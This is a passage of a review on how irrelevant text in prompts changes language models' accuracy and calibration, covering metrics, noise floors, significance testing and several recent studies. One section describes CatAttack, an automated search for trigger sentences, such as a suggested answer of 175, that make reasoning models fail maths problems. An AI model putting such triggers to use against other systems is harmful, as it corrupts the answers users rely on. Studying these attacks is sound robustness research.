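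The next step is to choose how many answers to collect for each version of a question. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 to each bare question and two after each of the ten additions, at temperature 1. Wu and colleagues chose 30 per form, after a trial in which the estimates settled at about 20. Kamal and colleagues set the temperature to zero and took one answer to each version, which takes less computation but distorts the size of the shift. If a question has two options, a fall in the probability of the right one from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a right answer into a wrong one at temperature zero, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer unchanged.

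Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can shift average accuracy. If the model answers with a single letter without reasoning first, and its operator makes the probabilities available, the researcher can save calls in a better way by using the probability of the right letter. This removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

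Before the main run, the researcher should write down the main comparison, the measure, the rules for excluding answers and the size of change that would matter. Someone who tests 20 types of addition that have no effect, each at the usual 5% significance level, should expect one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

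Showing that a model is stable takes more than a non-significant result. The researcher can set bounds in advance, say one point either way, and check that the whole confidence interval lies between them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind. It also uses a null test, in which the same analysis compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model. If the analysis regularly finds an effect there, it is faulty. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) similarly argues that the share of variance due to the form of a question can't be interpreted without knowing what the same calculation gives for data with no such effect.

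### Per-item change, INS and WTD

Zhang and colleagues define their measures with probabilities instead of single answers. Let sᵢ₀ be the probability that the model gets item i right without an addition, and sᵢⱼ the probability after addition j. The per-item change, averaged over M additions, is

Δᵢ = (1 / M) × Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

It is negative if the additions hurt. The mean change over all N items is the change in accuracy:

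Δ = (1 / N) × Σᵢ Δᵢ

Instability (INS) drops the minus signs before averaging, so that gains on some items can't cancel losses on others:

INS = (1 / N) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) covers only the items that suffered most. The researcher sorts the items by Δᵢ, keeps the worst K%, usually 10%, and averages their losses. If that leaves m items,

WTD = −(1 / m) × Σ Δᵢ, summed over the m worst items

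Suppose a test has ten items. The additions lower the probability of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.3 on one item, raise it from 0.2 to 0.7 on another and leave the other eight unchanged. The mean change is −1 percentage point, INS is 11 points and WTD is 60 points.

INS can miss some instability because it averages an item's changes across the added sentences before taking the absolute value. If one added sentence raises an item's probability by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, that item adds nothing to INS. Taking the absolute change for each sentence separately would avoid this, but two answers per sentence are too few to estimate each change well.

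### Why the measures need a noise floor

Researchers can't observe these probabilities, so they estimate them from a limited number of answers, and chance in those answers inflates both INS and WTD. If a model gets an item right half the time and is asked it twice with no addition, it goes from right to wrong in a quarter of such pairs and from wrong to right in another quarter, so correctness changes in half of them. For an item with probability p of a right answer, correctness changes in 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is still 9.5% when p is 0.95.

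Collecting more answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a model gets an item right half the time and answers it 20 times on each form, its two shares of right answers will differ by 12.5 points on average. A test made up of such items would show an INS of 12.5 points and a WTD of about 28 points even if the model's underlying accuracy were the same on both forms. WTD is higher because it is calculated from the items with the unluckiest draws.

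The noise floor is the average value that INS or WTD would have by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by bootstrapping, or drawing repeatedly from existing data. For each item, they draw one mock baseline group and ten mock addition groups, with replacement, from the 20 answers given without an addition. All the groups come from the same answers, so any difference between them is due to chance. They compute INS and WTD for this mock experiment, repeat the procedure 1,000 times and subtract the averages from the observed values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the observed INS was 6.7 points and the noise floor was 2.1, leaving 4.6.

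The researchers acknowledge that the subtraction is a rough correction. Chance inflates |Δᵢ| most when the true change is zero. When the true change is large, random errors in either direction roughly cancel, so there is little inflation to remove. The correction subtracts the floor anyway, so adjusted values tend to be too low.

A second calculation of WTD supports this. Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to pick the worst items and the other half to measure the loss on them, so that chance errors in picking the items wouldn't also inflate the measured loss. The result was higher than the floor-adjusted WTD in 31 of 32 combinations of model and test. It may still be too low, because half the answers are not always enough to identify the worst items.

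### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers 500 questions once each and gets 400 right. It then answers them again after an unrelated sentence, with these results:

| | Right with the sentence | Wrong with the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 375 | 25 | 400 |
| Wrong without it | 23 | 77 | 100 |
| Total | 398 | 102 | 500 |

Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, from 80.0% to 79.6%, but the answers to 48 items (9.6%) change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

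The usual test for such a table is McNemar's test, which takes its name from the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It uses only the items that flipped. If the sentence has no effect on overall accuracy, flips in the two directions should be equally common. With b flips from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 23)² / 48 = 0.08

The corresponding p-value is 0.77, so there is no sign of a change in accuracy. An exact calculation, which treats the 48 flips as tosses of a fair coin, gives 0.89.

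McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction, so it can't show whether 48 flips are more than chance would produce. If 200 items had flipped in each direction, χ² would be zero. The table doesn't show this either, because two very different models could have produced it. Model A always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the sentence caused all 48 flips. Model B always gets 352 items right and 52 wrong, and gets each of the other 96 right half the time. The sentence has no effect on Model B, but on average it still gets 400 items right with each prompt and flips on 48 between them.

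With 20 answers per form, the researcher could distinguish Model A from Model B. Model A would have an INS of 9.6 points and a floor of zero. Model B's INS and floor would both be about 2.4 points, so subtracting the floor would leave about zero. For a formal test, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the labels "with" and "without" among each item's 40 answers, recompute INS each time, and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the real one.

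Now imagine a split ballot in which 1,000 people answer one factual question, with 500 people seeing each form and the same totals of 400 and 398 right answers. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / 500 + p₂(1 − p₂) / 500) = 2.5 points

The model answered the same items in both forms, so its standard error depends only on the flips:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = 1.4 points

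The survey would need about 1,680 people per group to match that precision, and it still would not show how many people's answers flipped between forms. If the same 500 people could have answered both forms, without the first answer affecting the second, and the totals had been the same, anywhere from 2 to 202 of them might have flipped.

The model experiment still measures the change in accuracy fairly imprecisely, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.1 to +2.3 points. At this rate of flipping, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change would require about 7,500 items, each answered once per form. Collecting 20 answers to each item per form would cut the standard error to 0.3 points for Model B, whose flips are random. For Model A, the standard error would stay at 1.4 points, and only adding items would reduce it.

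### Clustered errors, mixed models and crossed designs

With 20 answers per form, 500 items produce 20,000 rows. Treating those rows as independent makes the standard error too small. The simplest remedy is to average the answers for each item and form, then compute the standard error from the 500 differences between forms. Another remedy is to bootstrap whole items, keeping all of an item's answers together, as Zhang and colleagues did for their confidence intervals.

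Items can also be related to each other, for instance when several questions concern one passage. A clustered standard error allows for this. If dᵢ is the change for item i and d̄ is the average change, then

SE = (1 / N) × √(Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄))

where the sum runs over every pair of items i and j from the same group, including each item paired with itself. If the items in a group tend to move together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated ordinary standard errors of this kind for accuracy on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered figure was three times the unclustered one. Unrelated trivia questions don't need this adjustment once the researcher has averaged the repeated answers.

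Kamal and colleagues used generalized estimating equations, a regression method that estimates average effects when answers to the same item are correlated. This is enough for claims about the particular forms in the experiment, but neither this method nor a bootstrap over items accounts for the possibility that other additions of the same type would have had different effects. That matters little for random letter strings if the strings are much alike, but it could matter a lot for ten handwritten sentences about a user's occupation.

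A mixed-effects model treats both the items and the additions as samples from larger populations. One version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + uᵢ + vᵢx + wⱼx

where p is the probability of a right answer and x is 1 with an addition and 0 without. The average effect is β₁. The term uᵢ represents how easy item i is, vᵢ is how far the effect on that item departs from the average, and wⱼ is the same for addition j. A large spread in vᵢ means that additions help some items and hurt others, much as a high INS does. Messing and Keller and colleagues both use models of this general kind. They need a reasonable number of additions, because three sentences can't show how much sentences vary.

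Factorial crossing is necessary when two features would otherwise change together. For example, a webpage differs from a short run of letter strings in both length and meaning. Crossing length with content gives four forms: short and meaningless, short and meaningful, long and meaningless, and long and meaningful. Comparing them shows the effect of each feature and whether content matters more in long texts. Huang crossed the wording, order and labels of yes-or-no questions for the same reason.

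A design with four forms, four rotations of the options, 500 items and 20 answers to each combination requires 160,000 calls. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot to find out which factors are worth varying. In a safety test where AI models graded the answers, using three prompt wordings and three graders cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Using all five wordings and three graders with eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

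## How much does irrelevant text change a model's accuracy?

Irrelevant text usually changes a recent model's average accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points, but it can completely change the answers to a few questions. The broadest evidence is the July 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which tested eight models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, as is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models answered in their own words on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

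The researchers put one of their ten 10,000-token runs of letter strings before each question. They switched off step-by-step reasoning, or set it as low as possible in models that didn't allow this. Mean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

The table shows each model's largest figures across the four benchmarks, so the numbers in one row can come from different benchmarks. INS (the average absolute change per question) and WTD (the average loss among the worst-hit tenth) are in percentage points, with the noise floor subtracted.

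| Model | Largest change in mean accuracy | Highest INS | Highest WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1's mean accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points. But on the worst-hit tenth of GPQA questions, its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 22.7 points, while gains on other questions kept the mean nearly steady. On MMLU-Pro, the most improved and most degraded tenths of questions together accounted for 88% of all the movement.

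Adding random letters before a question sometimes improved accuracy. When asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel. With the letters added, it correctly chose E. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA. The letters contained no scientific information, so the model may already have been able to answer some of those questions but failed when asked plainly, or the letters may have changed which options it preferred when guessing. Either way, a model can sometimes get more questions right than it does when given the questions alone.

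### Factual recall

SimpleQA is the most direct test of whether irrelevant text affects a model's recall of facts, because its questions need little reasoning and have no answer choices to guess from.

| Model | Accuracy on the bare question (%) | Change in accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |
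| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.4 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.5 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.1 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |

Seven of the eight models became less accurate, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. Across all eight, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accounts for half of that drop. Its INS was only slightly larger than its fall in accuracy, so nearly all of its movement was toward lower accuracy.

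Mistral Large 3's overall accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, but its accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 51.6 points. That drop alone would lower overall accuracy by about 5 points, so gains on other questions must have offset more than 3 of those points.

The number of facts a model knows doesn't fully explain the differences between models. GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 3 all got about 30% of the bare questions right, so their accuracy had similar room to rise or fall, but Mistral's INS was three to four times as high as the other two models'.

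Zhang and colleagues had another model compare right and wrong answers to the questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points, to see what kinds of mistakes it made. False factual claims made up 96% of the new errors on SimpleQA, while 62% of those on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes. Irrelevant text can therefore disrupt both recall and reasoning, and which problem appears depends largely on the benchmark.

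### Other kinds of text, and shorter ones

Users are unlikely to put 10,000 tokens of meaningless letter strings before a question, so the researchers also tested three more natural additions on GPT-5.4: random words, webpages and earlier questions. All three produced instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Earlier questions gave the highest INS on both, probably because they look most like the task. Letter strings gave the highest WTD of the four types on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so no type was consistently the most harmful.

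Different types of irrelevant text affected partly the same questions. In GPT-5.4, the correlation between the per-question changes caused by two types averaged 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. It was 0.70 in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model for which the researchers could avoid sampling noise by reading the answer probabilities directly. The true overlap in GPT-5.4 may therefore be larger than its correlations suggest.

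Even ten tokens of letter strings measurably affected the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4's worst losses kept growing as the text lengthened from 10 tokens to 10,000, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100 tokens.

The length of the irrelevant text also affected which answers changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with the changes after 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with the changes after 10,000. For GPT-5.5, these correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. A developer who tests a model with a short irrelevant sentence will therefore learn little about which answers will change after a long document.

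### Different models, different questions

Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that certain questions, perhaps badly worded ones, were fragile for every model. If there were such questions, a test designer could find and remove them. The average correlation between two models' changes across questions was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. When the 50 MMLU-Pro questions that each model lost most on were compared, two models shared about eight on average, while chance alone would produce about five.

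Sampling noise weakens correlations, so the researchers checked each model's consistency by randomly splitting its answers into two halves and comparing the changes in accuracy on each question. The changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and 0.60 on SimpleQA, averaged over the eight models. On MMLU-Pro, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. The pattern of fragile questions is therefore repeatable within a model, but it hardly carries over to other models. The changes correlated at only 0.01 even between two versions of Google's Gemma, from before and after its final stages of training.

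Irrelevant text can make one model get a question wrong, but that is little guide to which questions another model will get wrong. Studies of people usually find more consistent effects. The forbid/allow gap, for example, reappeared across countries, so a researcher can say something about the effect of those words without knowing who will answer.

The wording of a question did little to predict how GPT-5.4's answers changed. Three models judged whether each question was ambiguous or left out necessary information, and their judgments were unrelated to the changes. GPT-5.4's uncertainty on the question without the irrelevant text modestly predicted how much its answer would change, but not whether it would get better or worse.

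### One extra word

In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (May 2026), Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues tested a much smaller addition, a single word at the end of the question. They used 300 questions each from ARC-Easy (school science), GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and MMLU. The word was polite ("please", "kindly"), random ("banana", "giraffe") or toxic at one of three levels, from "silly" to strong profanity. In the main experiment, they set the temperature to zero and allowed each of seven models only one token for its answer.

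Shimgekar and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the one-token limit. The table shows accuracy on the bare questions in percent, followed by the change in percentage points after each type of word. Their paper gives relative changes, which look larger, so Gemma-2-2B's fall from 24.4% to 15.6% after profanity appears there as −36%.

| Model | One token: bare question | Polite | Random | Profanity | Free answer: bare question | Polite | Random | Profanity |
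|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | −1.4 | −4.4 | −2.7 | 76.2 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | +0.9 | −13.2 | −12.1 | 79.4 | +1.0 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | −1.6 | −3.4 | −3.1 | 38.2 | +0.4 | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7 | −4.1 | −3.6 | −2.6 | 39.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | −1.2 | −6.5 | −3.9 | 30.8 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
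| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 | −4.6 | −8.7 | −8.8 | 13.3 | +2.2 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1 | +0.7 | −1.1 | +0.7 | 18.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.6 |

An irrelevant word looks quite damaging when the model is limited to a one-token answer. With that limit, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 24 of 35 comparisons, including those for the two milder levels of toxicity. Without it, accuracy fell significantly in only four, and chance alone would produce about two significant results in 35. The average loss after a random word was 5.8 points with the limit and 1.5 points without it.

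The one-token limit probably makes models fragile because they can't correct themselves after the first token. A model that starts with a remark about the stray word, or with the first step of a calculation, has no tokens left for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results fit this explanation. Most of its loss came from arithmetic, where a random word reduced its accuracy from 82% to 53%, while its accuracy on the science questions fell from 36% to 34%. The word's position also mattered. Profanity at the end of the question reduced the number of Gemini's correct answers by about 21%, but profanity in the middle reduced it by only 2%.

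The one-token limit changed Gemini's accuracy more than any of the added words did. Its accuracy on the bare questions was 59% with the limit and 79% without it.

In the free-answer results, random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, though mostly by amounts too small to be significant. All four significant results were losses. Adding even one word therefore probably lowers accuracy slightly. These results are averages, so they could hide changes in both directions.

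### Do politeness and rudeness matter?

Popular advice on prompting sometimes recommends saying "please", or being rude. The right comparison for both is a neutral irrelevant word, because any extra word might have an effect whatever its tone. Averaged over the seven models, the changes in accuracy were:

| Added word | One-token answers (points) | Free answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | −1.6 | +0.2 |
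| Mildly toxic | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| Moderately toxic | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| Profanity | −4.6 | −1.1 |
| Random | −5.8 | −1.5 |

Shimgekar and colleagues emphasise that accuracy fell as the words became more toxic. But random words lowered accuracy slightly more than profanity did under both conditions, so rudeness is probably not the main problem. It seems more likely that models better handle words that people often put at the end of a message, such as "please", than words that are uncommon there, such as "banana".

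The results don't support the idea that courtesy or abuse makes a model more accurate. When models answered freely, the average difference between adding a polite word and adding profanity was 1.3 points. Models often differed from each other by more than that in how they reacted to the same type of word. However, a single word conveys little tone, and five of the seven models are small by current standards. A long, hostile message to a leading model could have a different effect, particularly if the model treats the hostility as a complaint about its earlier answers.

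### Why older studies found larger losses

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) made the idea in its title well known. Shi, Chen and colleagues inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of 100 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. For example, they added "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day" to a problem about how many fairground tickets Jeanne needs. Working step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence.

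Accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was unrelated, such as a remark about someone's shoe size. The model often used the irrelevant number in its calculation or left out a relevant one. One problem asked how much Maria spends in a year on soap that costs $8 a bar and lasts two months. The model correctly answered $48, but it answered $96 when the problem included a sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every ten months.

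People make this kind of mistake too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. A sentence about a neighbour's journey looks like part of the problem, so the reader has to work out that it doesn't matter, whereas a nonsense string like "grfogdm" is obviously irrelevant.

The design also made losses more likely than gains. The researchers chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, so a model with 95% accuracy could gain at most 5 points but lose up to 95. Even if the added sentences had improved some answers and spoiled others at random, the average would have fallen. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole drop of 22.6 points, and it doesn't explain why on-topic sentences did more harm. But it makes the drop hard to compare with average changes on tests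 where models start at 30% or 60%.

In the study, only 6 of the 100 problems were answered correctly with every irrelevant sentence the researchers tried, about 40 per problem. This figure also needs careful interpretation, because even a model with an independent 95% chance of success each time would get all 40 right for only 13% of problems.

Two years later, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) reported much larger losses, also on GSM8K, in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*. They added Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles until the prompt filled up to 90% of the text a model could take in. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 62.5 percentage points, equivalent to 35 of the 56 questions. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, fell by only 3.6 points, or two questions.

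Several features of the experiment explain why GPT-4o did so badly, and most have little to do with distraction by a single irrelevant fact. The question came first and the documents after it, under the heading "Below is some context you may find useful". The heading encouraged the model to use the documents, and the order put a lot of text between the question and the model's answer. On average, models gave no answer to about 30% of these prompts. One model, asked how many apps were on a boy's tablet, wrote about an American military medal and the International Date Line instead.

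When the same researchers added a few harmless details to the problem, such as that Claire is a fitness enthusiast who likes a protein-rich breakfast, GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall. The experiment used 56 questions, with mostly one attempt at each, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few points. The result does show that the large drop in accuracy came from the volume and placement of the text, not from irrelevance alone.

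### Look-alike text and meaningless filler

More recent experiments on context length still show large losses on some tasks. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a question and a short passage containing the answer, then added passages from other questions before that passage. As the total length grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in one passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several places.

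Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, with five times as much text, all of it meaningless. Its accuracy didn't change on MMLU-Pro and fell by 0.7 points on SimpleQA. The two studies gave the model different tasks, but model strength can't explain the contrast, because the model was the same. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it could ignore everything before the question and answer from memory, whereas in Dhara and Sheth's it had to find the right passage among others of the same kind.

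Length probably explains less of the HotpotQA result than it seems to. Most of the fall, 17 points, came between 256 and 512 tokens, and even 512 tokens is short by current standards. The researchers kept a passage of at most 256 tokens that had to contain the answer, but it may often have left out another fact needed to answer the question. They also marked an answer wrong if it still differed from the expected phrase after minor tidying, so some "errors" may have been correct answers in other words. The paper is careless in places. According to its text, the smaller of the two models had the larger fall on HotpotQA, but its table lists falls of 24.5 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 27.0 for GPT-4.1.

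*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct next word in all but one of the models tested, while text that resembled the question could raise it. When asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". After the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", it shifted towards "Spanish". The added sentence shows that the answer should be the name of a language, so it may not count as irrelevant, even though it contains no evidence about Argentina. Studies that average results for such sentences with results for true filler can get a figure that doesn't reflect the effect of either.

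### Random additions and deliberately chosen ones

Zhang and colleagues chose their letters at random, whereas an attacker would try many additions and keep only those that lowered accuracy. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of search in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* and called it CatAttack.

"Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM" used GPT-4o to add words before or after 1,618 maths problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve, revising the additions up to 20 times until V3 gave a wrong answer. This succeeded on 574 problems. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons at length, failed on 114 of those altered problems. The researchers then checked altered problems by hand and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning, so many of the apparent successes were correct answers to a changed question.

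From the rest, they selected three additions that could follow any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which the paper describes as a threefold increase. But the 4.5% includes every problem where any of the three irrelevant additions led to a wrong answer. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, three attempts without any addition could produce at least one error up to 4.4% of the time.

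When each addition was tested alone, the savings advice multiplied R1's errors by 1.7 and the suggestion of 175 doubled them. The sentence about cats, which gave the attack its name, had no effect on R1 (a factor of 1.0), although according to the paper's summary it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. It multiplied the errors of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by 1.24.

The most effective addition for R1, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", was also the least irrelevant, because a reader could reasonably take it as a hint about the answer. In one geometry problem, R1 calculated a length of 94, ran into an apparent contradiction, and settled on 175 because the question had mentioned it.

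## Does irrelevant text change a model's calibration?

Irrelevant text can change both how confident a model is and how often it is right, and calibration depends on both. Very few studies have compared calibration with and without irrelevant text. The clearest one found that irrelevant text made small models somewhat more overconfident, but the effect seems to depend on how researchers measure confidence.

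### Three kinds of confidence

Irrelevant text could affect the three measures of confidence (answer probability, stated confidence and agreement across repeated answers) differently. For example, it can lower the probability of "Liverpool" from 0.8 to 0.6 while leaving it the most likely answer.

The model generates its stated confidence as further text, so this number and the answer's probability can change independently. A model could keep writing "90%" while the probability of its answer falls, or write "95%" because a longer prompt looks more informative.

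If every repeat uses the same added sentence, agreement between the answers roughly follows the answer's probability. If the sentences vary, agreement also depends on whether they lead the model to different answers. For example, a model might always answer Liverpool after one sentence and always answer Napoli after another. Its answers would then agree perfectly for each sentence but split evenly when the two sets are combined.

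### What the Brier score and ECE can miss

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.8 in each and gets 80 right. Its ECE is 0, and its Brier score is

0.80 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.20 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

Adding an irrelevant sentence then reduces the number of right answers to 75, while confidence stays at 0.8. ECE rises to 0.05 and the Brier score to 0.19. If confidence had also fallen to 0.75, ECE would still be 0, but the Brier score would still have risen, to about 0.188, because the model gets fewer answers right.

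Both scores can stay the same even when answers change, because the changes can cancel out. This would happen if the sentence made ten right answers wrong and corrected ten wrong ones, all at a confidence of 0.8.

Chance also inflates ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gave a confidence of 0.8 on each of 100 questions would have an ECE of about 0.03 on average, because it would rarely get exactly 80 right. Chance inflates ECE further when the answers are sorted into several confidence groups. A rise of 0.05 in one run of 100 questions is therefore weak evidence of worse calibration.

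### Stated confidence with and without irrelevant text

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models a question and a passage that supported the right answer, and asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. They then added two irrelevant passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average confidence rose, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose moderately.

The models' confidence scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Irrelevant passages lowered it by 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 15.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Passages that were on topic but didn't answer the question lowered it less, by 4.6% and 10.7%. Passages supporting a wrong answer had about the same effect on AUROC as irrelevant ones, but they raised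 ECE by 31.6% and 35.1%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that having more information made the models overconfident. That is plausible, but the prompt presented the passages as search results, which suggested they might be useful. None of their settings used meaningless text of the same length, so length alone could also explain the overconfidence.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) supports the idea that added context can raise stated confidence directly. The researchers took a model's reasoning on a problem, removed the last 64 tokens and asked how confident the model was. On average, the same reasoning got a higher confidence score when the problem came with additional context than when it stood alone, so differences in reasoning quality can't explain the gap. But the comparison doesn't measure how well confidence matched accuracy.

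One other study, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), compared ECE with and without irrelevant text. In one test, the researchers put text from a set of arithmetic problems before science and trivia questions. Confidence, accuracy and ECE changed less than when the added text came from the same field as the question. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that on-topic sentences harm arithmetic more, but it is hard to reconcile with the AUROC results in *NOVA*, where irrelevant passages did more harm than on-topic ones.

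*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) measured Llama-3.1's confidence in medical diagnoses using token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence. All three measures varied substantially when text with no diagnostic value was appended. This variation is undesirable, but it doesn't show whether calibration got worse on average.

### Answer probabilities can move differently

Irrelevant text may make a model's answer probabilities less extreme, even if it raises stated confidence. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked four small models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage drawn from Wikipedia. For each question, they calculated a margin:

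m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The margin is positive when the model favours "yes", and its size reflects the model's confidence. The passage changed it in a fairly regular way:

m with passage ≈ a × m without passage + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about whether an object was in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so the passage shrinks the margin and pushes the model towards "no". If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a "yes" with a probability of 0.95 would fall to 0.64, and one with a probability of 0.80 would fall to 0.43, flipping the answer. A "no" with a probability of 0.95 would hardly change, and one with a probability of 0.80 would rise to 0.86.

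As expected from this pattern, answers flipped most often where the original margin was small. Shuffled Wikipedia text produced the same general trend, so the passage's meaning isn't the main cause. But when the prompt introduced the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image", the share of flipped answers on one test rose from 4.3% to 42.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B. That introduction gives the model a reason to use the passage, so the larger figure isn't purely an effect of irrelevant text.

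Wang and colleagues didn't report ECE, and calibration may have either improved or worsened in their experiment. LLaVA's accuracy on the object questions fell by only 0.7 points. If the model was overconfident when it answered "yes", lower probabilities could have improved its calibration on those answers.

Shimgekar and colleagues, who added a single word to each question, also examined the answer probabilities of the five open models in their experiment. They calculated entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are spread over more options:

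H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

In the regressions, entropy rose with the toxicity of the added word, with statistically significant coefficients of 0.071 on ARC-Easy, 0.059 on MMLU and 0.013 on GSM8K. The differences between models were much larger, with coefficients of about 0.6 to 0.9 in either direction on ARC-Easy.

Perplexity, which is higher when the model gives its own output a lower probability, fell very slightly on two of the tests as toxicity rose and didn't change significantly on MMLU. Entropy can rise even when perplexity falls. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and profanity then raises the first to 0.62 and spreads the other 0.38 evenly over 38 unlikely tokens. Entropy triples, from 0.67 to 2.05, but perplexity falls slightly because the model's chosen answer has become more probable.

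These regressions are only indirect evidence about the effect of irrelevant text. They relate uncertainty to the word's toxicity, but random words such as "banana" reduced accuracy the most despite having low toxicity scores. They also don't compare confidence with accuracy, so they don't measure calibration.

### A study of "distractors" that are not irrelevant text

Chhikara (2025) reports in *Mind the Confidence Gap* that "distractors" can greatly improve calibration. These distractors are plausible wrong answer options, not irrelevant text. Nine models first answered factual questions in their own words, then chose among the right answer and three distractors.

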